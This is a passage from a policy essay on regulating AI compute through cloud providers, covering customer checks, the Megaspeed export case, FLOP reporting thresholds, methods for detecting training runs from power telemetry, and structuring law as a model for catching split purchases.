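As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. According to the paper, existing security is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers handle their share of it, but not against well-funded experts. As a record-keeper, the provider stores information on who rented what, so that investigators can trace a model after it has caused harm.

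As a verifier, the provider checks who the customer is and whether the customer's activity matches what it declared. Providers can already count operations, and can probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference using data they collect anyway. They cannot confirm what data a model was trained on without looking at the customer's files.

As an enforcer, the provider refuses or withdraws service. It can easily close an account, but it cannot currently block a particular model without inspecting what the customer is running.

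The paper treats reporting as a separate matter, because a provider could do all of this and tell the government only when officials asked. It also suggests a way to spare the provider from judging how dangerous a project is. Before a large run, the customer would have to prove that it had notified the government. The provider would withhold the chips until it received that proof, which a sales team can check much more reliably than it can assess the risks of an AI model.

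The paper offers a conceptual model rather than a finished policy, and uses Biden's order as its main example of record-keeping. No American law has since given cloud companies the wider role the paper describes, in which they would help check and enforce AI rules.

### California's vetoed customer checks

California came closer to binding providers at home. In 2024 its legislature passed *SB 1047*, a bill containing what a California State Assembly analysis called "know your customer" requirements. They applied to anyone operating a computing cluster when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", the bill's term for the large models it regulated.

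The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, log the IP address and time of each access, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly. It would have had to keep its compliance records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

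The list doesn't mention beneficial owners, which is a large gap. The bill also let operators accept a company's contact details instead of information that identified an individual, which protects privacy but makes it easy for a shell company to hide who is behind it. The clause didn't require operators to report customers unprompted.

Operators could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later violations, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. A single large customer can be worth tens of millions of dollars, so a first fine would have been a minor expense.

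Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) acknowledged that the bill covered companies providing computing power as well as developers. The bill's successor, SB 53, places the main duties on developers, according to a California Legislature summary (2025).

### What to ask the customer

Egan and Heim's list starts with much the same information a bank requests: proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. The provider would check this against government registries. Most customers should have it ready because their banks have already asked for it.

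Egan and Heim would identify owners with much the same 25% test that banks use, but would also ask for each person's aliases and nationality. The 25% threshold may be too high for export control, since a foreign backer who owns 24% and has no formal control would not appear in the file.

Checking names against a blacklist has a similar weakness, because a listed company can own one that isn't listed. A provider that searches only for the customer's name may miss the connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule that would extend its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

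The customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, but the provider can compare it with the customer's later behaviour, as a bank does. If a company says it will only run a finished model but then orders the kind of tightly networked cluster that training requires, the provider has reason to ask why.

The source of payment may reveal more than the purpose. A six-month-old company with no sales cannot pay $20 million out of its own earnings, so somebody else is paying. The provider should find out who, even if the money arrives from an account in the customer's name.

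If a customer repeatedly used enough compute to train a covered model, SB 1047 would have required operators to repeat the checks before each use. This could be tedious if every new job counted as a use. Egan and Heim's scheme is more practical because the provider repeats the checks when the customer buys more than its project should need, or when its pattern of use changes.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, illustrates how much a customer check can miss, although no authority has officially found that it smuggled any. The company began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed later imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia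 chips, about 136,000 chips.

Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed bought its servers through Aivres Systems, a Californian arm of the Chinese technology company Inspur, rather than directly from Nvidia. American officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts. One landlord, DayOne, rented 18 megawatts to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). That was only one lease, so it doesn't show that any chips were missing.

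According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

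On 23 November 2026 Commerce moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with the law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

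The listing immediately affected landlords. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia advised its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies. DayOne told its banks that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to people cited in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026).

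An ordinary identity check would probably not have stopped Megaspeed from buying chips, because it was a real company with a real chief executive. An ownership check would have led to the British Virgin Islands company and then to the founder. Whether Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent would have depended on whether 7Road's sale was genuine, which a share register can't establish.

The mismatch between imports and floor space was a better clue, but someone had to combine the seller's records with the landlord's to see it, because a seller knows only its own deliveries and a landlord only its own building. This is a good reason to make sellers and landlords send their records to the same office that cloud companies report to, even though neither knows much about the final user.

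### An intake file for 4,000 chips

Tamarin Logic, an invented Singapore company, asks an American cloud company for 4,000 H100s for 120 days. At two dollars per chip-hour the order is worth about $23 million. At 40% utilisation the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the European figure of 10^25. The cloud company puts together this file:

| Item in the file | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
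|---|---|---|
| Registry extract and tax number | Tamarin exists and is in good standing | Whether it does any real business |
| Director's passport and a video call | A real person accepts responsibility | Whether the director takes orders from somebody else |
| Ownership chart: founder 60%, offshore fund 40% | Who Tamarin says owns it, in a signed statement | Who put money into the fund |
| Search of government blacklists | None of the names given is on a list | Whether an unnamed owner is |
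| Stated purpose: a model that reads shipping documents | What later use should look like | Whether the purpose is true |
| Deposit from Tamarin's Singapore bank account | A bank has accepted Tamarin as a customer | Where the money came from before that |
| Declaration that Tamarin will not sublet | A ground for ending the contract if it is false | Whether somebody else will use the chips |
| Order for a single, tightly networked cluster | The hardware suits a large training run | What kind of model Tamarin will train |
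| Log-in addresses, once service begins | Which networks connect to the chips | Who is at the keyboard, or whether the address is a disguise |

The cloud company needs to ask about two entries before anyone signs. The offshore fund owns enough of Tamarin that the cloud company should ask who is behind it. The stated purpose also looks modest for a $23 million order. Tamarin names the fund's manager and explains that Tamarin wants to cover forty languages. The explanation is plausible, and the cloud company accepts the order.

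In the fifth week, most log-ins start coming from the network of a second company, which also pays the next invoice. Tamarin says the second company is a client. Tamarin signed the contract, but the second company now pays and appears to decide what runs on the chips, so the cloud company opens a file on it and asks for the same documents.

The second company refuses to provide them, and the cloud company suspends the service on day 35. By then the chips may have performed nearly 5 × 10^24 operations. If the second company has been saving copies of its partly trained model elsewhere, as developers routinely do in case of a crash, it can rent chips from another provider and resume training from a saved copy.

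## Setting the threshold and defining what is suspicious

When the cloud company suspended Tamarin Logic, it had a user who would not identify itself, but no evidence of a crime. A bank in a similar position at least knows which crimes to suspect, because terrorist financing and money laundering are themselves offences. Training a large AI model is normally lawful, and no American or European law forbids it at any size, so a rule requiring providers to report "suspicious" training runs has to specify what they should suspect.

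### What would the provider suspect?

A breach of export controls most resembles a financial crime. If the operator of an unlicensed data centre in Norway finds signs that a Chinese firm is behind a customer with 800 H100s, it can identify the rule that may have been broken, and its evidence is the kind a bank collects, such as ownership papers, payments and log-in addresses. A drafter could write this ground for reporting in one sentence. But the export rules don't yet cover chips rented inside the United States, so a cloud company with all its data centres there would seldom have anything to report on this ground.

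The provider could instead look for breaches of a licensing or safety law. If developers needed a permit to train above a certain size, a provider could ask to see the permit and report anyone who trained without one. Neither the United States nor the EU requires such a permit. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer only has to notify the Commission, and a provider cannot tell whether the developer has done so without being shown the notice. Compliance with other safety duties is even harder to observe. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) pointed out that cloud companies can see when a customer uses a lot of computing capacity, but would probably have to rely on the customer for information about safety testing and security breaches.

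A third possible ground for suspicion is that a customer does something different from what it said it would do. Banks already apply a similar test to transactions that don't fit the customer, and a provider could apply it to both foreign and domestic customers. But changing a business plan is legal. A start-up that rents chips to run a chatbot may decide three months later to train its own model, and a report would only tell the government that the company had changed its strategy.

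A legislature could create the missing offence by requiring large customers to declare what they will use the chips for and making it a crime to lie. Customers would also have to update the declaration when their plans change. A provider that noticed that a customer's use didn't match its declaration would then suspect a specific offence, and an honest customer could correct the mismatch by filing an update. But a developer who truthfully declared a reckless project would not be committing this offence.

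None of these grounds directly covers the customer people worry about most, who trains a model in order to hurt somebody.

### A report based on size

A threshold report avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't accuse the customer of anything or require the provider to judge the customer's motives. The provider works out how much compute the customer has used or ordered and files a report if the total exceeds a published figure.

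The official who receives the report can compare it with information the cloud provider doesn't have. Suppose a developer has told the government about a run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and its provider reports 2 × 10^26. The official should contact the developer about the difference. The provider would have found nothing odd about the larger number because it never saw the developer's notice.

However, a report based only on a purchase's size gives little indication of danger, and it misses every project below the threshold. It makes sense to keep suspicion reports as well, but only for grounds that a provider can recognise, either a likely breach of export controls or a declaration that looks false. A general duty to report "dangerous AI development" would force sales teams to guess which purchases qualify.

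### What to count

| Unit | Who can count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Chip seller or cloud company | The same sum buys more computation as chips improve |
| Chips | Chip seller or cloud company | A B200 does more than twice the work of an H100 |
| Chip-hours | Cloud company, from its bills | An hour on a slow chip counts the same as an hour on a fast one |
| TPP | Chip seller or cloud company | A chip that runs for a day counts the same as one that runs for a year |
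| Total FLOP | Developer, or cloud company by estimate | The cloud company has to assume how hard the chips worked |

A fixed dollar threshold for compute would miss larger and larger training runs as computing costs fall. The threshold for bank cash reports has the opposite problem, because inflation has brought more transactions above it. Discounts could also keep a large compute purchase below a dollar threshold, since a cloud company that invests in a developer may supply part of the compute as credits.

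TPP suits chip sellers and total FLOP suits cloud companies, for the reasons given in the first section. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes two ways to estimate total FLOP. A theoretical estimate uses billing records and an assumed utilisation, as in the first section's calculation. An empirical estimate uses hardware measurements, such as how busy each processor was.

The theoretical estimate is good enough to trigger a report. The government should publish the speed to use for each chip and a single utilisation figure, so that two providers with identical customers reach the same estimate. A developer that thinks the estimate is too high can supply its own measurements.

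### A run of 10^26 operations

With the H100's actual 16-bit speed in place of the first section's round figure, a run on 32,500 chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days comes to

32,500 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 10^26 FLOP

H100 prices vary with the provider and contract length. At $2 per chip-hour the bill would again be about $140 million, and at $3 it would be $210 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth as much.

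These results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated that the same total would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The lower utilisation explains only about 6,000 of the extra chips, so the estimate must also be based on a slower chip or include a margin.

A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number has. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers at 2 × 10^15 operations per second, about twice its 16-bit speed, and suggests that leading developers now mostly use 8-bit numbers for the main stage of training. At the same utilisation, the 32,500 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 45 days, for half the money. A provider that assumed 16-bit numbers would record only half the operations. The official table should therefore give each chip's 8-bit speed, or the law should weight operations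 by their number of bits, as TPP does.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's 10^25 threshold has been enforceable since August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Besides relying on the threshold, the Commission may designate a model that poses systemic risk if the developer failed to notify the Commission about it, under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces.

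The 10^26 threshold no longer has any force at the US federal level. It lapsed with President Biden's executive order. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which had also used the threshold.

California law still uses the figure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Like the AI Act, it places duties on developers, not cloud companies.

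### How many reports a year

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many models would have passed each threshold by the end of each year. Its median forecast for 10^25 was 45 models by the end of 2025 and 77 by the end of 2026, or about 32 new models in 2026. The totals for 10^26 were 7 and 24, or about 17 new models. By 2028, the yearly additions would rise to 48 for 10^25 and 34 for 10^26.

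Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects that around 30 notable models in total will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its estimate is about 10 in a less aggressive scenario and about 80 in a more aggressive one.

Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and the higher threshold has probably covered fewer models than predicted. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024.

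Better counts are hard to get because the leading developers publish so little. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, the newest from about mid-2025, and another 22 that it can't rule out. It estimates some of them from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own tests on models of known size. A reasonable guess for 2026 is around 30 new models above 10^25 and between 5 and 15 above 10^26. Providers would also report failed runs and unreleased models, but even if these tripled the total, they would file only about 90 reports a year.

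A rule that counted purchases instead of training runs would produce many more reports. A customer that rents about 8,000 H100s for a year can perform 10^26 operations, even if it only uses them to answer users' questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were 10% to 15% of the total, the world had between 11 and 17 million. That is enough for roughly 1,400 to 2,100 customers with 8,000 each. The real number would be far lower, since OpenAI alone had enough for more than 200 such customers. But with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the maximum would be ten times higher, and most of the reports would concern companies that weren't training anything large.

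### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If, for example, better methods halved the amount needed every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2027, and a threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had already fallen outside regulation under a rule based on 10^26 alone.

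Developers also spend heavily on computing after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss this later training. SB 53 and the AI Act both count it, but a cloud company may encounter it only as a separate job months later, or not at all. Letting a finished model work longer on each answer can also improve its results, but this doesn't add to the training total under any rule.

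Counting the later stages of training wouldn't bring the recent Claude models above 10^26, though. Anthropic's figures already include those stages, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The writer sees this as bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a developer who learned the same methods could soon train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to monitor. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said only "most" of its models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. Outside estimates for Mythos are around 10^27, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt calling his own estimate speculation. If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10^26 still catches the strongest models but misses those just below them.

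Cheaper chips create the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold will cover more models over time. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and a training run that only a few companies could afford in 2024 will be routine for many by 2028. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, and concludes that regulators will have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models.

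So a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep catching a given capability, or raise it to follow only the leading developers. Egan and Heim wanted the threshold reviewed regularly. They thought that more efficient training might call for a lower figure, and that a society better able to handle AI's effects might accept a higher one.

The next revision of the threshold is already in dispute. Anthropic described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the lower figure could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. He said it is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 he associates with leading models.

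McCandlish replies that the change might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. That may be true, but a large company can also absorb compliance costs more easily. Sacks's objection is stronger against some duties than others. Safety testing and published plans could be a real burden for a developer that spends $14 million on a run, but a short form that its cloud company fills in from billing records would not. A legislature could therefore set the reporting threshold at 10^25 and keep a higher one for the expensive duties.

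Other measures might track capability better than raw compute does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as a first filter for deciding which models need closer evaluation. It also mentions "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. A cloud company can't make that adjustment because it doesn't know which algorithms its customer uses.

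In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Only the developer can measure loss, so a loss figure could supplement a provider's report but couldn't trigger one.

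Regularly revising the threshold is therefore the most practical response, provided the revisions are made. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold without new legislation. An American statute could go further and make the threshold expire every year unless the agency renews or changes it, much as FinCEN's order on cash near the Mexican border has an end date.

### Telling training from other work

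A provider that reports only training runs has to distinguish them from its customers' other workloads. It can start with its billing records, which *Governing Through the Cloud* notes are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters running. Some record how busy each chip's processor and memory are.

According to the paper, a large training run would likely use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic patterns among them and little traffic to the outside world. Chips running a chatbot, by contrast, exchange data with users all day.

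Training and inference also differ in electricity use. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), though the power can fall to 20% or 25% of its maximum within seconds and then recover. Demand for inference varies more randomly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres that found about 3% spare power capacity during training, because the chips all peak together, and about 21% during inference.

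Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training using only a power meter for the whole building. In each step of a training run, which takes about a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Their software follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding anything, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

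A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. The researchers combined the evidence from many periods, which cut the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand per day. In their tests, an operator who tried to hide a run sometimes succeeded, but needed far more compute to train an equally good model. But all the power data came from a model of a data centre, and the researchers had not checked its inference part against real measurements.

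Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine basic readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. These readings reveal nothing about the customer's code or data. The researchers' software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, partly because training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest of the jobs they had disguised.

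The false-positive rate was about 3%, but most alerts could still be wrong. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 were undeclared training runs, the software would probably find all 20 and also flag about 30 innocent jobs, so three in every five alerts would be wrong. The experiments used machines with no more than eight chips. Training across several chips was easier to recognise than training on one, but a run on 32,500 chips could look different in ways that nobody has yet tested.

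These readings are more useful to a cloud company than to a regulator watching a developer's own data centre. The cloud company controls the machines, so it can trust what they record. A developer that owns its chips could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. Without such hardware, an outside power meter would be safer.

Neither method can show what a model is for. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to classify, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does in ordinary use. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every alert led to a report to a regulator. It suggested asking customers to declare their work, checking the declarations automatically, and following up when the result is unclear.

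### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Why it matters | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A customer that declared inference uses steady power for weeks, with little outside traffic | It may be training a model | It is processing a large archive or testing a model in bulk |
| An order far exceeds what leading models need | The stated project may be false | The customer is reserving capacity for several projects |
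| Nobody can explain where the money comes from | Somebody else may control the project | A new investor has asked for confidentiality until a public announcement |
| Large amounts of data move to or from a restricted country | A prohibited user may be behind the account | The customer is collecting public text in that country's language |
| The customer won't show that it has notified the regulator | It may be avoiding a legal duty | It expects to stay below the threshold |

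Several of these signs come from Egan and Heim's list of "high-risk" features. The power pattern is hard to fake cheaply, but it has many lawful causes. For example, Kimpson and colleagues point out that bulk testing can produce the same regular pattern as training.

A provider should ask the customer to explain a mismatch before reporting it. Suppose a company that declared inference shows the first sign in the table. If it produces a contract to transcribe ten million hours of radio broadcasts, and the amount of data entering the cluster fits that job, the provider can record the explanation and doesn't need to file a report. If the company says it has started training a model, it can update its declaration, and the provider adds the run to the total that counts towards the threshold. If the company insists that it is only running a chatbot, but almost no data leaves the data centre, the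 provider has good reason to suspect a false declaration and should report the mismatch.

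## Purchases split to stay below the threshold

A customer whose order would trigger a report could place several smaller orders instead. Bank customers have long done this with cash, so American banks must add up each customer's cash transactions each day. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is also a crime, and a bank that suspects it may have to file a suspicious activity report.

### How a bank adds up cash

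A bank must combine cash transactions at all its domestic branches when calculating the daily total for the $10,000 cash report, according to the eCFR's *Aggregation*. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at each of two branches on the same day, the bank must report the $12,000 total, provided it knows that both deposits are by or on behalf of the same person.

The rule doesn't catch a customer who deposits $6,000 on Tuesday and $6,000 on Wednesday, because it counts each day separately. It also misses a customer who splits the money between two unconnected banks, since neither knows about the other's deposit. Even sister banks may not have to combine their figures. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), one bank took deposits as agent for another in the same group. FinCEN said the second bank had to add them up only if its staff knew about them or its existing systems showed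 them. A bank with poor systems therefore has less to report. A compute rule should instead require providers to have a system that can add up a customer's purchases across accounts.

FinCEN also considered a money transmitter whose customer had handed cash to two of its agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other, but the transmitter knew about both transactions. FinCEN cited the rule that a firm must report any total above $10,000 that it knows about. A cloud company could be in the same position if one developer rented its chips through two resellers.

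Under FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can drop that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address or repeatedly pay one another's bills. If two such businesses then deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports the combined $11,000.

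Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), car dealers, jewellers and other businesses that receive large cash payments must add up payments for the same or related transactions over 12 months. They must report within 15 days of the payment that takes the total above $10,000. The 12-month count is a better model for compute than the bank's daily count, because a training run can last for months and the customer may pay in instalments.

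### The crime of structuring

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who splits transactions to evade a cash report, tries to do so, or helps someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

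The offence is much broader than the counting rule. It covers cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks, on any number of days, according to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that federal bank supervisors share. The customer's purpose makes the transactions illegal, and the Supreme Court had to decide how much prosecutors must prove about that purpose.

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but not a cashier's check for the whole debt. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

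Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). The law at the time punished only people who broke it "willfully", and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". She gave the example of a small-business owner who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

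The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, because investigators had generally not collected evidence that the defendants knew the law. People already convicted also asked the courts to reopen their cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. Congress removed the willfulness requirement that September. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew about the reports and split the cash to avoid them. The owner in Ginsburg's example would therefore be committing a crime today, even if all her money was legally earned and she did not know that splitting deposits was illegal.

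A bank usually can't tell a customer's purpose from the amounts alone. The NCUA (2025), which supervises credit unions, says the October 2025 guidance on deposits near $10,000 applies to a series of deposits as well as to a single one. The FFIEC says the bank may still need to look into the customer's history.

### Seizures of lawful money

For years the IRS, the American tax agency, was less careful than that. It could seize money without charging anybody if it had probable cause to suspect someone of structuring. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed these seizures in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

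The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. They dropped five that did not belong in the sample and could not classify 23 others. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was involved in any crime other than structuring.

The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases, though some of the other owners may have been hiding something that investigators never found. In the other 231 cases, the government seized and kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

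Agents generally interviewed owners only after seizing their money. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic defence or explanation, and in 43 of these the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a 90-day deadline. The money may also have affected which cases officials pursued, since state and local agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80% of what the government kept.

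The sample left out seizures based mainly on another crime, such as drug dealing, so the 91% figure doesn't establish that most people who split deposits are honest. The figure does show that a pattern of deposits is weak evidence of anything beyond the splitting itself. In October 2014, at the start of fiscal year 2015, the IRS stopped pursuing money from legal sources in structuring cases except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring, whatever the source of the money, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. Congress put a similar limit into law in 2019.

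Split compute orders would be even weaker evidence. Developers often rent from several providers because no single provider has enough chips available, or because one offers a discount. If officials suspended service whenever they saw several medium-sized contracts, they would mostly interrupt lawful work. They should ask the customer for an explanation first.

A legislature could still make it an offence to split compute purchases to avoid a report. It should then require providers to print the rule on the order form, so that customers know about it and can't claim ignorance. The Treasury once proposed making banks tell cash customers about the structuring law, but withdrew the idea in 1989. A notice to compute customers would cost almost nothing because there are so few large ones.

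A simpler rule would require large customers to declare all the compute they use for a project, whoever supplies it. Only the customer is certain to know the total. Officials would then have to prove only that the declaration was false and that the customer knew it, not why the customer used four providers instead of one.

### Four ways to split a compute purchase

| How the customer splits it | Rule that would catch it | Who holds the data |
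|---|---|---|
| Over time | A running 12-month total | The cloud company |
| Over accounts and affiliates | One total for all companies under common control | The cloud company, if it knows who controls them |
| Over several providers | A central office adds up every provider's figures | Each provider holds only its own part |
| Between owned and rented chips | Chip deliveries count alongside rentals | Sellers, cloud companies and the developer |

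Splitting purchases over time is the easiest kind to deal with, because the cloud provider already has the bills. The main choice is the period over which to add them up. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders used a calendar year, so an order for October to March would have been counted in two parts. A running total for the previous 12 months avoids this, but it also adds up unrelated jobs, including a year of answering users' questions. The provider could leave out work that the customer has declared as inference, as long as the cluster's behaviour fits the declaration.

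For accounts and affiliates, a compute rule should reverse FinCEN's presumption and count companies under common control together unless they show that they operate independently. A bank has many small business customers, and most companies with the same owner do run separately. But a cloud company has few customers near the threshold, and wrongly combining two of them would only lead to an unnecessary form.

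There is some precedent in export law. The August 2026 text of American trade regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, includes a rule for data-centre operators with advance approval. The rule measured an operator's computing power across the company and all its parents and subsidiaries, and capped the share that certain operators could install outside specified countries.

The 25% ownership test that banks use to identify owners would group too many companies together if providers used it to decide whose purchases to add up. An investment fund might own 30% of five competing AI start-ups without controlling any of them, and the total of their compute would be meaningless. The provider should identify everyone who owns 25% or more, but add up purchases only across companies that the same person or company controls.

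This still depends on knowing who is in control, and a shell company can hide that. FinCEN's practical signs of a shared business help here because they don't depend on ownership papers. The cloud company can check whether two supposedly separate customers have the same payer, the same staff logging in to both accounts, or large files regularly moving between them.

No single provider can detect a purchase split across several providers. Egan and Heim recognised this in 2023 and said that providers would need to work with one another and with the government to reduce evasion. A central office could add up a customer's purchases, but only if providers also report purchases below the threshold. If the full report is due at 10^26 operations, providers might have to file a short record at 10^25.

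The office could instead wait until one provider raises a concern, then ask every large provider about that customer. American investigators already query banks this way by sending them a suspect's name. Asking only about suspected customers would expose far fewer customers' records to the state, but standing records would be better at finding a large project that nobody had noticed.

Splitting between owned and rented chips is the hardest to measure, because sellers report capacity and cloud companies report use. The office can convert one into the other:

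FLOP = total TPP ÷ 16 × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds

Dividing TPP by 16 removes the bit length it includes, assuming 16-bit numbers. A developer that owns 5,000 H100s has about 79 million TPP. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The office would add that to whatever the developer rented over the same period.

The result is only an estimate, because by then the chips may be idle, working on something else or held by another company. It would be a good reason to ask the developer for a signed total, but too weak to justify a penalty.

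### One investor and three providers

Suppose an investor controls three companies, Larkfield, Moss End and Penhallow, which rent chips from three cloud providers. Providers must file a full report when a customer passes 10^26 operations in 12 months, and a short record at 10^25. The amounts below are in units of 10^25 operations.

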